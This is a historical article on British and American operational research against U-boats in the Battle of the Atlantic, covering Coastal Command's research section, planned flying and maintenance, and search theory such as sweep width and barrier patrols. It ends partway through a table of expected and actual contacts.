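# Anti-submarine operational research in the Battle of the Atlantic

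## The U-boat war and the scientists who studied it

In the Second World War, small groups of British and American scientists studied how aircraft and ships hunted German submarines in the Atlantic and advised commanders on how to do it better. They worked mostly with equipment the crews already had. They collected reports of patrols and attacks, compared the results with what they calculated should have happened, and looked for the reasons for any differences. The British called this quantitative study of operations in progress "operational research". The best known group was the Operational Research Section (ORS) of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that protected shipping and hunted submarines from the air. The US Navy formed its own group in 1942.

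Britain imported about half its food and most of what it needed to wage war, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's account of the campaign. German submarines, or U-boats, tried to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, believed it made no difference where a ship was sunk, since the Allies had to replace it anyway.

### What a U-boat could do

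A U-boat of 1941 was closer to a torpedo boat that could submerge than to a modern submarine. Diesel engines drove it on the surface and charged its batteries. The diesels had no air under water, so a submerged boat ran on its batteries until they were flat. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar who has written on Coastal Command's research, gives the ranges below for the 500-ton type. The times are range divided by speed.

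| | Speed | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the surface | 6 knots | 14,000 miles | about 97 days |
| On the surface | 17 knots | 2,800 miles | about 7 days |
| Submerged | 4 knots | 65 miles | about 16 hours |
| Submerged | 6 knots | 28 miles | under 5 hours |
| Submerged | 8 knots | 14 miles | under 2 hours |

The slow transatlantic convoys of 1941 made at least 7½ knots. A submerged U-boat could just about keep pace with one for an hour and three quarters before its batteries ran out. On the surface, at 17 knots, it gained more than nine miles on the convoy every hour, so it could get ahead and wait. A U-boat therefore had to surface to cross the ocean, chase convoys and recharge its batteries. Lancaster University's history of the ORS quotes Patrick Blackett, the physicist who founded the section, calling this the "fundamental scientific background to the whole campaign".

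Aircraft mattered for the same reason. They were a serious danger to a U-boat on the surface, although Dönitz once joked that a U-boat had as little to fear from an aeroplane as a mole has from a crow. That was roughly true only for a boat deep under water. In 1944 the Germans first fitted large numbers of boats with the schnorchel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesels while submerged.

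### Convoys and wolf packs

A convoy was a group of merchant ships sailing together, escorted by warships. It filled only a few square miles of ocean, and a lookout could see it from perhaps twenty miles beyond its edge, so forty ships in convoy were not much easier to find than one ship, while sailing separately they would have given a U-boat forty chances to find a target. A U-boat that found a convoy also had to face its escorts. Lieutenant Commander Gardner, a naval historian, described both advantages at the symposium published as the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992).

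In the *Start of Wolf Packs* chapter of *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, the US Navy analysts Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) estimate that about 4,100 ships a month sailed in convoy from April to December 1941. They estimate that U-boats sank about 14 of these a month, or a third of one per cent.

Dönitz countered convoys with the wolf pack, a group of U-boats that his headquarters directed by radio. Headquarters strung the boats out in a line across the shipping route. The first to sight a convoy reported its position, course and speed, then hung back and shadowed it, sending a signal that the others could home in on. Gathering the pack usually took twenty hours or more. After dark the boats attacked on the surface, with little more than their conning towers showing. They ran between the escorts into the columns of ships and fired all their torpedoes if they could. The Royal Navy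 relied on asdic, the early form of sonar, which could not detect a surfaced boat. In October 1940 a pack sank more than half of the 34 ships in Convoy SC 7, and within days another sank twelve from Convoy HX 79, which had eleven escorts.

The method had two weak points. It needed a great deal of radio traffic, which the Allies could intercept, and it needed boats free to move fast on the surface. A single aircraft near the convoy could spoil an attack without hitting anything, by forcing the shadowing boat to dive and fall behind.

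### The campaign from 1940 to 1945

At the outbreak of war Germany had only 26 ocean-going U-boats, against the 300 Dönitz thought he needed, and they mostly attacked ships sailing alone. After France fell in June 1940, U-boats could sail from French Atlantic ports instead of going round the north of Scotland, and from July they attacked convoys on the surface at night. Their crews called this period the "Happy Time". It ended in March 1941, when British escorts killed two of the most successful U-boat commanders and captured a third.

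The number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic doubled between April and August 1941, from about 18 to about 36, but the average boat sank much less shipping than before. In September 1940 about seven boats sank about 300,000 tons; a year later about 35 boats sank 200,000 tons. By then escorts accompanied convoys all the way across, and British codebreakers were reading enough German radio traffic for the Admiralty to steer convoys around the packs. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian who had served in the wartime navy, cautiously estimated that this rerouting saved about 300 ships in the second half of 1941. He thought it did more to decide the battle than the sinking of U-boats in the convoy battles of 1943.

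After the United States entered the war, the U-boats moved to the American east coast, where they found ships sailing alone past lit shorelines. The US Navy did not begin coastal convoys until mid-May 1942. That year U-boats sank 1,160 ships, totaling more than six million tons. From late summer, Dönitz shifted his main effort back to a part of the mid-Atlantic beyond the reach of most land-based aircraft.

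The crisis came in the spring of 1943. More than 100 U-boats were at sea in the Atlantic for most of the period from October 1942 to June 1943, according to Sternhell and Thorndike's chapter *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*. By Walton's figures, U-boats sank 108 ships in March 1943, and 14 U-boats were lost. In May the Allies destroyed 41 U-boats, according to *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* (Fisher, 1993), and Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

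The reversal was sudden in the convoy battles, but the rate of exchange had been moving against the U-boats for much longer. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) puts it at 62,000 tons of shipping for each U-boat lost in 1941, 45,000 tons up to the end of 1942, 28,000 from January to April 1943, and 5,000 in the second half of April. March 1943 hardly stands out on this measure, since the loss of 108 ships for 14 boats is just under eight ships per boat, about the rate at the end of 1942.

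Historians still disagree about how close the Germans came to winning. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, think the U-boats had a chance of a temporary victory in the winter of 1942–43, though they do not dispute that the Allies would have won in the end. Historians also do not agree on a single cause for the U-boats' collapse in May 1943. *Numbers are Essential* attributes it to reinforcements: six new support groups of warships, escort carriers, and two more squadrons of very long-range aircraft in addition to the existing one. Fisher adds codebreaking and radar. Neither list includes operational research, and any claim about what the scientists achieved has to take these other causes into account.

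The U-boats came back to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1943 with a torpedo that homed on the sound of propellers, but they lost heavily and withdrew again. From June 1944 boats with schnorchels worked in British coastal waters, where aircraft had much more trouble finding them. The last sinkings were on 7 May 1945.

### Coastal Command and its scientists

Coastal Command began the war with sixteen squadrons, which had 180 front-line aircraft and 60 in reserve. The Admiralty trusted asdic to deal with submarines, so the Command's first task was to spot German warships breaking out of the North Sea. Air Vice-Marshal Wilfred Oulton, who flew in the campaign, told a Royal Air Force Historical Society symposium that none of these aircraft could attack anything effectively. The special anti-submarine bombs proved useless. A flight commander adapted the Navy's depth charge, which explodes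 at a pre-set depth, and it became the main weapon.

By the autumn of 1941 things were slightly better. The Command's Whitley and Wellington bombers could work efficiently out to about 400 miles, Catalina flying boats thinly covered the next 200, and a single squadron flew the Liberator, which had a much longer range. Some aircraft had an early radar that could detect a surfaced U-boat, but crews could seldom attack a contact effectively at night until they got an airborne searchlight in 1942.

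Radar first brought the scientists in. In the autumn of 1940 John Kendrew came from the government's radar laboratory to show squadrons how to use the new sets. In March 1941 Blackett, who had already organised a research group for the Army's anti-aircraft guns, became scientific adviser to the Command's chief. Fighter Command had already had a research section since 1939, and Merrill, an engineer who writes on naval technology, traces the name "operational research" to an air-defence exercise of 1938.

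The ORS formed under Blackett in June 1941, according to the Air Ministry's chronology, which this report follows. Some accounts put its start in late 1941. Walton's account can give that impression because he describes the section as a subsidiary of the Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry, which opened in October 1941.

In January 1942 Blackett became director of naval operational research at the Admiralty, and E. J. Williams, a Welsh physicist, took over the section. Williams had already written the section's most admired early paper, an analysis of air attacks on U-boats. He too left for the Admiralty at the end of 1942. Harold Larnder, from Fighter Command's section, succeeded him, followed by C. H. Waddington, a biologist. Cecil Gordon, a geneticist, led the work on aircraft maintenance.

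Walton gives the group's average strength as about 16, with two or three assistants, and it never had more than about 25 members. They included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists, and six were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. They refused to do the Command's routine statistics, which a separate office handled, so they had time to study problems nobody had assigned them.

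Much of what historians know about the ORS's successes comes from the ORS itself. Waddington wrote his history, *O.R. in World War 2*, as an official report in 1946; it was published only in 1973, according to the bibliography of the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. The Air Ministry's volume is based mainly on accounts that the wartime sections prepared after the war, but its preface warns that many results came from staff officers and scientists working together. It seems wise to apply that warning to every success credited to the ORS.

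### From flying hours to a sunk U-boat

The scientists' work on aircraft is easiest to follow as a chain of four links:

**U-boats sunk = flying hours × sightings per hour × attacks per sighting × sinkings per attack**

This is true by definition, because the hours, sightings and attacks cancel out. It is useful because it splits one discouraging number into four, each of which someone can measure and try to improve. The figures in this table are invented.

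| | Flying hours | Sightings per hour | Attacks per sighting | Sinkings per attack | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 40% | 5% | 1 |
| Twice the flying | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 40% | 5% | 2 |
| Twice the sighting rate | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 40% | 5% | 2 |
| Twice the attacks per sighting | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 80% | 5% | 2 |
| Twice the lethality | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 40% | 10% | 2 |
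| All four doubled | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 80% | 10% | 16 |

At the starting point, 10,000 flying hours produce 50 sightings, 20 attacks and one sunk U-boat. The number sunk is the product of hours flown, sightings per hour, attacks per sighting and lethality (the share of attacks that sink the U-boat). Doubling any of these doubles the number sunk, and modest improvements in all four can combine into a large one. But twice the flying may take twice the aircraft, crews and fuel, while twice the lethality might take a new setting on a fuse.

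The links do not all have the same room to grow. Between April and December 1941, on Sternhell and Thorndike's figures, aircraft made about 27 sightings a month, turned about 18 of them into attacks, and sank the U-boat in about 2½ per cent of those. That comes to roughly one U-boat every two months. Had crews attacked every boat they sighted, the total would have risen by only half. Lethality could in principle have gone up fortyfold, and by 1944, the Air Ministry says, it had reached about 40 per cent for attacks on a visible U-boat. (The 1941 figure covers all air attacks, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

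The rates in the chain, such as sightings per hour and attacks per sighting, affect one another. A lookout who spots U-boats from farther away makes more sightings, but many of those extra boats dive before the aircraft arrives, so attacks per sighting fall. Flying more over the same water can lead U-boat crews to stay submerged by day, which lowers sightings per hour. A change that is predicted to double results may therefore achieve a good deal less at sea.

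The other is that sinking U-boats was not the only aim. In October 1941 U-boats sank no ships within 400 miles of a Coastal Command base, even though aircraft were sinking hardly any U-boats, and the chain does not measure that effect. The American historian Arthur Marder argued that the number of U-boats did not matter so long as they had to keep out of the way and the cargoes arrived. John Terraine, the British historian who opened the symposium, thought this too dismissive. He could see only one sound way to force U-boats to keep out of the way, which was to sink so many that the rest lost the will to attack.

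## Planned flying and maintenance in Coastal Command

In its first reports on increasing flying hours, the ORS advised that a bigger offensive against U-boats would need more aircraft. The Air Ministry historians call this a truism, though the advice helped the Command to win an allocation of American aircraft. The ORS then looked at how many hours squadrons could fly with the aircraft they already had.

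The RAF called an aircraft "serviceable" if it was fit to fly, and "unserviceable" if it was under repair or inspection, or waiting for mechanics or spare parts. The share of a squadron's aircraft that are serviceable seems a natural measure of its performance. In December 1942 Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, complained that his Stirling bombers had contributed nothing worthwhile for some time. The Stirling squadrons could seldom get even half their aircraft serviceable, according to the RAF Museum's *Bomber Harris*.

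The Stirling's low serviceability probably reflected real problems with the aircraft. But a squadron can also raise its serviceability by flying less, because an aircraft that stays on the ground needs hardly any repair.

### Why high serviceability can mean less flying

A hypothetical squadron has 20 aircraft and ten repair gangs. After every 25 hours in the air, an aircraft needs five days' work from one gang. Crews, fuel, spare parts and good weather are plentiful, so only mechanics are in short supply.

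If all ten gangs work continuously, each finishes six aircraft in a 30-day month, for a total of 60 repairs. Each repair allows another 25 hours of flying, so the squadron can sustain at most 1,500 hours a month, however it arranges its patrols. But with all ten gangs busy, ten aircraft are always under repair, so at most half the squadron is serviceable.

If headquarters insists that three quarters of the aircraft always be serviceable, only five can be under repair at any time. The squadron commander cannot speed up repairs, so he has to cut flying until aircraft need repair less often. Half the gangs then have nothing to do, and the squadron flies 750 hours.

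| Serviceable aircraft | Unserviceable aircraft | Gangs working | Repairs in a month | Flying hours in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 (90%) | 2 | 2 | 12 | 300 |
| 15 (75%) | 5 | 5 | 30 | 750 |
| 10 (50%) | 10 | 10 | 60 | 1,500 |
| 6 (30%) | 14 | 10 | 60 | 1,500 |

In the last row, four aircraft are waiting for a maintenance gang. The other six would each have to fly more than eight hours a day to reach the same total hours, so the squadron gains nothing by letting serviceability fall below 50 per cent.

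The best level depends on the number of mechanics per aircraft. If this squadron had only five gangs, its best level would be exactly 75 per cent.

In practice, aircraft break down at irregular intervals. If ten maintenance gangs had an average of exactly ten aircraft to work on, on some days there would be only eight, and two gangs would be idle. Keeping a short queue of broken aircraft prevents this but slightly lowers serviceability.

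### The trial with No. 502 Squadron

Williams began this work in 1942 under Gordon's supervision. For a report dated 15 November 1942, the ORS worked out how much time aircraft spent in the air, under maintenance, waiting for spares or tools, and fit to fly but not flying. It concluded that a squadron needed the right level of serviceability, which was not necessarily a high one.

It also concluded that maintenance work rises in proportion to hours flown. A squadron of 20 aircraft flying 1,752 hours a month creates twice as much maintenance work as one flying 876, but the RAF then assigned mechanics according to the number of aircraft. Gordon's scheme reversed the usual order of planning, so that the Command would first decide how much a squadron was to fly and then fit the maintenance to it.

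According to the Air Ministry, the trial squadron was No. 502, which flew Whitley bombers. The ORS drew up the squadron's flying plan. The squadron flew routine anti-U-boat patrols whenever the weather allowed, so no serviceable aircraft stood idle. The planners then added sorties (single flights by one aircraft) one at a time to the programme for each day of suitable weather, until there was always an aircraft waiting for mechanics. After that, one observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour.

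The ORS also recorded how the mechanics spent their time. A queue of aircraft shows that the maintenance organisation as a whole is busy, but there could still be too many men in one trade and too few in another.

In three of the trial's five months, No. 502 Squadron flew 61 per cent more hours per aircraft than its own previous maximum, and 79 per cent more than the best average any squadron had reached over a single period. Its earlier peak was therefore about 11 per cent above that best average, so the squadron had not been idle before the trial.

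The trial was compared with the squadron's previous best, and a comparison with an ordinary month would have shown a larger gain. But the Air Ministry gives no figure for the other two months, there was apparently no second squadron flying the old way at the same time, and men may work harder when a scientist is recording what they do. These doubts might reduce the 61 per cent, but they probably don't explain all of it. The maintenance organisation had hardly changed, except that it now always had work, and the Air Ministry attributes most of the gain to the planning of the flying.

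### Breakdowns after inspection

Gordon's scheme took the amount of maintenance per flying hour as given, but Waddington's group also asked whether some of that maintenance was useful.

Aircraft went in for routine maintenance after every 50 flying hours. The ORS counted the unplanned repairs in each ten-hour period after an inspection. Repairs were most common just after the inspection, then fell to about six per ten-hour period, and had not begun to rise again by 40 to 50 hours. If inspections prevented breakdowns, repairs should have been rarest just after one and become more common as the next fell due. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". Ignizio (2010) republished the data in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* and named the effect.

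Repairs were common straight after an inspection, which suggests that mechanics should have disturbed less of the aircraft or worked more carefully. Repairs did not increase towards the end of the 50 hours between inspections, which suggests that inspections could have been less frequent. Some of the early breakdowns may have come from new parts that failed soon after mechanics fitted them, but that would still be a reason not to replace working parts.

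Later evidence supports both findings to some extent. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Error* reports that when a group of British maintenance organisations sorted their errors by type, 39 per cent were faulty installation and 16 per cent were damage through inattention. An inspection could cause breakdowns through such errors, but the figures do not measure how often this happens.

In 1966 the US Military Airlift Command began inspecting its C-141 transports by the calendar instead of by hours flown, so some aircraft flew much more than others between inspections. *Aircraft Planned Inspection Policies* (Cohen, 1972), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that aircraft that flew many hours appeared to perform no differently from those that flew few.

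The most direct modern test is a 2025 study by Daniele Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter, described in AOPA's *Quantifying maintenance risk*, a column for private pilots. They used American light-aircraft records from 2008 to 2024 to compare 983 accidents and serious incidents caused only by the aircraft with 579 caused only by people. Both kinds clustered soon after inspections, mainly because many private aircraft fly very little between annual inspections. Scarpazza and Hutter therefore used the human-caused cases as a baseline, assuming that pilots' mistakes are unrelated to when the aircraft was last inspected.

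Measured this way, the risk from the aircraft was 33.8 per cent above the baseline in the first hour after inspection and fell to the baseline after 31 hours. It was lowest at 188 hours and rose above the baseline again after 327 hours.

In his column, Mike Busch suggests that light aircraft might be safer with inspections every 300 hours or two years. The study gives some support for this, but few light aircraft go that long without an inspection, so the later part of the curve must be based on few cases. The study also cannot show how many accidents the existing inspections prevented.

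Ignizio writes that better inspections, with better schedules and instructions, raised the effective size of Coastal Command's fleet by more than 60 per cent. AOPA gives a similar figure and credits longer intervals and less scheduled maintenance. Both figures appear to come from the 61 per cent from No. 502 Squadron. If so, they apply one squadron's result from three good months to the whole Command, and they credit inspections with a gain originally attributed to planned flying.

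Ignizio also treats it as a failure that only about 20 of the roughly 40 Liberators at Ballykelly, in Northern Ireland, were ready to fly at any given time in July 1943. By Gordon's reasoning, that might have been about the right number.

### Weather and the choice of bases

At the end of 1942 Coastal Command asked the ORS to study the flying it lost to weather. The first study found that one group cancelled about 16 per cent of the sorties it had ordered, four fifths of them because of weather and most of the rest because of minor faults in the aircraft. Another 10 per cent ended early, and the ORS counted these as half as useful as a full patrol, a loss of 5 per cent. It estimated that a further 5 per cent were never ordered because the weather was plainly bad. In all, the group lost about a quarter of the flying it wanted.

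The records omitted sorties that nobody had ordered, so the Command told its groups to schedule every sortie they wanted, whatever the forecast, and to record why any did not take place. The improved records again showed a loss of about a quarter across the Command.

Squadrons could recover much of this loss. When fog cancelled a patrol, the mechanics could catch up on aircraft waiting for maintenance, and the squadron could fly more on the next clear day. Over a long period, maintenance labour limited flying hours, so a plan that allowed for the right number of non-flying days need not lose any hours overall. But a patrol missed during a convoy battle lasting a few days could not be made up later.

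Weather also affected where aircraft should be based. In 1944 U-boats were using the northern route between Iceland and the Faroes, and the Scottish bases could provide half or more of the required sorties on only about half the days. The two groups concerned fell short of half on 27 days, ten because of weather at the bases and 17 because of weather over the patrol area. Better-placed airfields, especially around the Moray Firth, could reduce the first problem but not the second. Walton writes that the ORS advised against expanding some bases closer to the U-boats because bad weather would allow fewer sorties from them than from bases farther away.

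Aircraft also wasted hours after take-off. In late 1941 a quarter of the aircraft sent to escort convoys never found them, and beyond 600 miles from shore only 40 per cent found them. This was partly because the convoy positions given to crews were wrong by an average of 35 miles along the convoy's course and 15 miles across it.

The ORS recommended searching a larger area and making more use of radio. In the most successful method, the aircraft transmitted continuously while a ship took a bearing on the signal and sent it back in a short message, to reveal as little as possible to listening U-boats. Between September and December 1943, fewer than one per cent of aircraft using this method failed to meet their convoy.

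### Resistance and limits

Planned flying required a squadron commander to deliberately keep a queue of unserviceable aircraft. He could reasonably object that, in an emergency, the hypothetical squadron could send up 15 aircraft at 75 per cent serviceability but only ten at 50 per cent. A force that mostly waits for an attack may be right to keep nearly all its aircraft ready. Gordon's argument suited Coastal Command because the command flew patrols every day for years, but the argument was weakest during a convoy battle.

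The clearest record of opposition comes from Transport Command, which formed its own research section in 1944 under J. J. Vincent, a former colleague of Gordon's. The command's technical officers welcomed the section's reports on maintenance, but senior officers feared that the scientists were going beyond their role as advisers.

Extending the scheme was slow because each type of aircraft needed its own calculation of how much it could fly and how many mechanics that would take. By mid-1943 the ORS had a separate group for planned flying and maintenance, which eventually became the section's largest. The scheme's introduction also coincided with an unexpected need to convert some four-engined aircraft to very long range, according to a history posted by Weapons and Warfare. These aircraft could not fly patrols during conversion.

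Planning could only remove idle time. Once the mechanics were fully employed, more flying required more mechanics or less maintenance per flying hour. A squadron short of spare parts or aircrew would reach its limit sooner.

The RAF kept the system after the war. *Planned Flying and Planned Servicing*, a chapter of an RAF manual amended in 1955, tells units to plan for the number of unserviceable aircraft that will keep the servicing staff efficiently employed. It also sets out the order of work on each aircraft, so that three men do not try to work in one cockpit at once, and provides a card for every tradesman listing his tasks, tools and average times. The manual claims that this saved 10 to 30 per cent of the labour and at least halved the time an aircraft spent in servicing. Those savings came from reorganising the maintenance, which the Whitley trial had left almost unchanged.

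## Search theory and the sweep width

Planned flying gave Coastal Command more hours in the air, but it was harder to judge whether those hours produced enough sightings. A squadron that flew 200 hours and saw one U-boat might have kept a poor lookout or searched water that held hardly any U-boats. To tell which was true, analysts had to calculate how many sightings a patrol should produce.

ASWORG, the US Navy's research group, did most of the formal work. In *Search Theory*, Morse (1974) dates the group's first report on the problem to May 1942. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, set out the full theory in *Search and Screening* (1946). That work was still confidential when Koopman (1957) published a reworked version of one chapter in *The Theory of Search*.

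### Sweep width and sweep rate

Suppose an aircraft flies in a straight line past a surfaced U-boat. If the U-boat lies almost under the aircraft's track, the crew will very probably see it. If it lies ten miles to one side, they probably won't. The chance of detection, plotted against the distance to either side of the track, gives a detection curve. The sweep width is the area under that curve:

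**W = ∫ p(x) dx**

Here x is the distance from the track, and p(x) is the chance that the crew detects a U-boat the aircraft passes at that distance.

For example, a crew might see every U-boat within one mile of the track, half of those between one and four miles, and none farther out. On each side this adds up to 1 + ½ × 3 = 2½ miles, so the sweep width is five miles. The crew misses some boats inside the five-mile strip and sees some outside it, but the total number seen is the same as if they had seen every boat inside the strip and none outside it.

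The sweep rate is the sweep width times the searcher's speed. At 125 knots, a five-mile sweep width gives 625 square miles an hour. If there is one surfaced U-boat in every 125,000 square miles, the crew should make a sighting about every 200 hours.

In *Offensive Search*, another chapter of their 1946 report, Sternhell and Thorndike give typical sweep rates in square miles per hour:

| | Surfaced U-boat | Submerged U-boat |
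|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, by eye in good visibility | 1,250 | about 0 |
| Aircraft, by radar | 2,500 | about 0 |
| Ship, by radar | 100 | about 0 |
| Ship, by sonar | 15 | 15 |

At these rates, one aircraft with radar could sweep a square of ocean 100 miles on a side in four hours, while five ships with sonar would need about six days. Ships were therefore of little use for searching open ocean, though aircraft could do little against U-boats that stayed submerged.

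### The inverse-cube law

Koopman derived a detection curve for visual search from how people scan the sea. An observer's eyes rest on one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jump to another. Each glimpse has a small chance of detecting the U-boat, usually by its wake.

From an aircraft, a wake looks smaller with distance because any object's apparent area shrinks with the square of the distance, and because a flat patch on the water is also increasingly foreshortened, by a factor of roughly the aircraft's height divided by the distance. The wake's apparent area is therefore proportional to h/r³, where h is the height and r the distance. Koopman assumed that the chance of a sighting in any one glimpse is proportional to this area, so it falls to an eighth when the distance doubles.

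Adding up all the glimpses as the aircraft flies past gives Morse's version of the curve, for an observer who watches the forward half of the view:

**p(x) = 1 − exp(−kh/vx²)**

Here v is the aircraft's speed, and k depends on the size and contrast of the wake, the visibility and the observer's alertness. The exponent contains x² and not x³ because a U-boat farther from the track stays in view for longer. The area under the curve is W = 2√(πkh/v). For a sweep width of five miles, the curve gives these chances:

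| Distance from track (miles) | 1 | 2 | 2½ | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sighting | 86% | 39% | 27% | 8% | 2% |

About 30 per cent of the sightings are of boats more than 2½ miles from the track.

A second observer who searches independently doubles k but widens the sweep by only 41 per cent, because the sweep width varies as the square root of k. Doubling the aircraft's speed narrows the sweep by 29 per cent, but the sweep rate still rises by 41 per cent because the aircraft flies twice as far in the same time. Flying higher also widens the sweep, until haze begins to hide the wake.

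The law assumes that the aircraft flies low compared with the distance to the U-boat, that the observer scans evenly, and that each glimpse is independent of the last. But real observers lose time looking back at whitecaps. Morse argues that such false alarms reduce k without changing the general form of the equation. As evidence, he describes people looking for a particular book on randomly arranged shelves. Their success follows the same kind of exponential curve, at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute.

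### Measuring the sweep width

The theory gives the shape of the curve, but k must be measured. Morse recommends a test course, in which experimenters scatter dummy targets over a band at least three times as wide as the expected sweep width and send an observer down the middle. If the observer finds 20 of 60 targets in a band 15 miles wide, the sweep width is 15 × 20/60, or five miles.

Tests of sweep width need to resemble real patrols. Morse reports that radar aircraft hunting U-boats had sweep widths a half to a third of those the manufacturers claimed. The manufacturers had tested a perfectly tuned set with an expert operator, while the patrols used worn sets and tired men. A planner who relied on the manufacturers' figures would have spaced the tracks too far apart and left large gaps.

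Analysts also estimated sweep widths from actual sightings. ASWORG's *Anti-Submarine Operations by CVE Based Aircraft* (1944) covers 58 U-boat sightings by aircraft from American escort carriers between March 1943 and February 1944. For each sighting with enough data, the analyst calculated the U-boat's distance from the aircraft's track as a fraction of the visibility. The number of sightings fell roughly linearly from a peak near the track to almost none at the limit of visibility. Half the U-boats sighted were within three tenths of the visibility from the track.

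He then assumed that crews saw practically every surfaced U-boat they flew over. On that assumption, they would see half of the surfaced boats within the limit of visibility, which makes the sweep width equal to the visibility. Sternhell and Thorndike's theoretical figure is lower, at 11 miles for an aircraft at 2,000 feet in 15-mile visibility. The carrier figure may well be too high, because nobody recorded the boats that crews missed. If crews saw a third fewer boats at every distance than he assumed, including directly below them, the sightings would show the same pattern.

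### Random search

An aircraft with sweep width W that flies L miles sweeps an area of WL. If a U-boat is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A, and the aircraft's tracks never overlap or leave that area, the aircraft's chance of finding the U-boat is WL/A until it has covered the whole area.

Now suppose the tracks cross one another at random. Cut the swept strip into n short pieces and scatter them over the area. Each piece has a chance WL/nA of landing on the U-boat, so the chance that every piece misses is (1 − WL/nA)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller and more numerous, this approaches exp(−WL/A). The chance of finding the U-boat is therefore:

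**P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)**

With a sweep width of five miles, 780 miles of flying and an area of 10,000 square miles, WL/A is 3,900/10,000, or 0.39. A perfect search would have a 39 per cent chance of success, and a random one has 1 − e^(−0.39), or about 32 per cent. The shape of the detection curve affects a random search only through the sweep width.

A crew flying evenly spaced parallel tracks does better than one searching at random. If the inverse-cube law holds, the crew can still miss targets, because the chance of detection falls gradually with distance from the track. The table compares random, parallel-track and perfect searches for the same area and sweep width.

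| Miles flown | WL/A | Random | Even tracks, inverse-cube law | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 780 | 0.39 | 32% | 38% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 86% | 99% | 100% |

Wind and navigational errors shifted crews off their planned tracks, and the U-boats moved during the search, so Sternhell and Thorndike use the random formula as a fair approximation to an actual search plan. With little flying, the columns give nearly the same results.

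### Dividing the flying between areas

Each extra mile flown in the same area adds less to the chance of a sighting than the last, so a planner should be wary of searching any area thoroughly. In an example from ASWORG's carrier report, tracks spaced at twice the visibility give an even chance of sighting a surfaced U-boat. A quarter of that spacing raises the chance to 97 per cent, but the same flying then covers only a quarter of the area. Since the U-boat is equally likely to be anywhere in the full area, the closer search has about a 25 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent for the wider one.

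The carriers' aircraft flew out along one spoke, across the rim, and back along the next spoke, so their tracks crowded together near the ship. The report recommends parallel tracks at right angles to the carrier's course instead. In its worked plan, 14 aircraft search an area of 200 by 250 miles in one day with about 70 per cent coverage.

If a U-boat is more likely to be in some areas than others, the planner should always send the next hour of flying where it adds most to the chance of success. Suppose one U-boat has a 75 per cent chance of being in one area of 10,000 square miles and a 25 per cent chance of being in another of the same size. The sweep width is five miles, and the random search formula applies.

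At first, a mile flown in the more likely area is worth three times as much as a mile flown in the other. Its value falls as the aircraft searches without success, because the U-boat becomes less likely to be there. After about 2,200 miles the two areas are equally promising, and from then on the planner should divide the flying evenly.

| Miles flown | All in the likelier area | Split 3 to 1 | Split evenly | Best division |
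|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 26% | 22% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 65% | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 91% | 92% | 93% |

Dividing flying among areas in proportion to the chance that the submarine is in each wastes some of it when little is available, but works nearly as well as the best division when there is more. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the method for finding the best division to searches in which the chance of detection does not follow the exponential formula.

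Sternhell and Thorndike point out that if weather makes U-boats three times harder to detect in one region than in another, a patrol there is worthwhile only if the region has at least three times as many U-boats per square mile.

The same reasoning favours following up a recent contact. After an hour, a U-boat with a top speed of 20 knots must be within 20 miles of its last known position, which leaves about 1,260 square miles to search. After ten hours the area is a hundred times larger. Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that searching around the contact is more productive than ordinary patrol for about 10 to 20 hours. Around Trinidad, from August 1942 to January 1943, aircraft on such hunts made one contact per 125 flying hours, compared with one per 342 on routine patrol.

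### Barrier patrols

When U-boats have to pass through a known stretch of water, aircraft can patrol across the route and let the boats come to them. Sternhell and Thorndike recommend a pattern called the crossover barrier.

Suppose U-boats are heading south at 10 knots through a passage 100 miles wide, and one aircraft is always on patrol at 120 knots. If it flies straight back and forth, its track relative to the boats is a zigzag, with too much overlap near each turn and wide gaps at the opposite edge. In a crossover patrol, the aircraft slants about eight miles south on each crossing to keep pace with the boats, then flies eight miles north along the edge of the passage before it slants back. On a map, the crossings form an X closed at both sides.

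Relative to the boats, the crossings are now parallel and about nine miles apart. With a five-mile sweep width, the aircraft therefore detects at most about 55 per cent of the boats. A second aircraft halfway round the pattern would halve the spacing and, in theory, close the barrier.

But a U-boat could travel 65 miles submerged at 4 knots, far enough to pass under this patrol without surfacing. To catch boats that knew about the patrol, the Allies needed to cover a band of sea too wide to cross on one battery charge. They could do this in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach their French bases.

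### Expected and actual contacts

The calculation is most useful when its prediction is wrong. Sternhell and Thorndike applied it to patrols by the Moroccan Sea Frontier, the US Navy command off Morocco. They used the hours flown in each zone, the estimated number of U-boats there, and an assumed sweep width of five miles to calculate how many contacts the aircraft should have made.

| Distance from base (miles) | Expected contacts | Actual contacts | Share achieved | Effective sweep width (miles) |
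|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 83 | 5 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 200–400 | 58 | 5 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 400–600 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 600–800 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Total | 191 | 26 | 14% | 0.7 |

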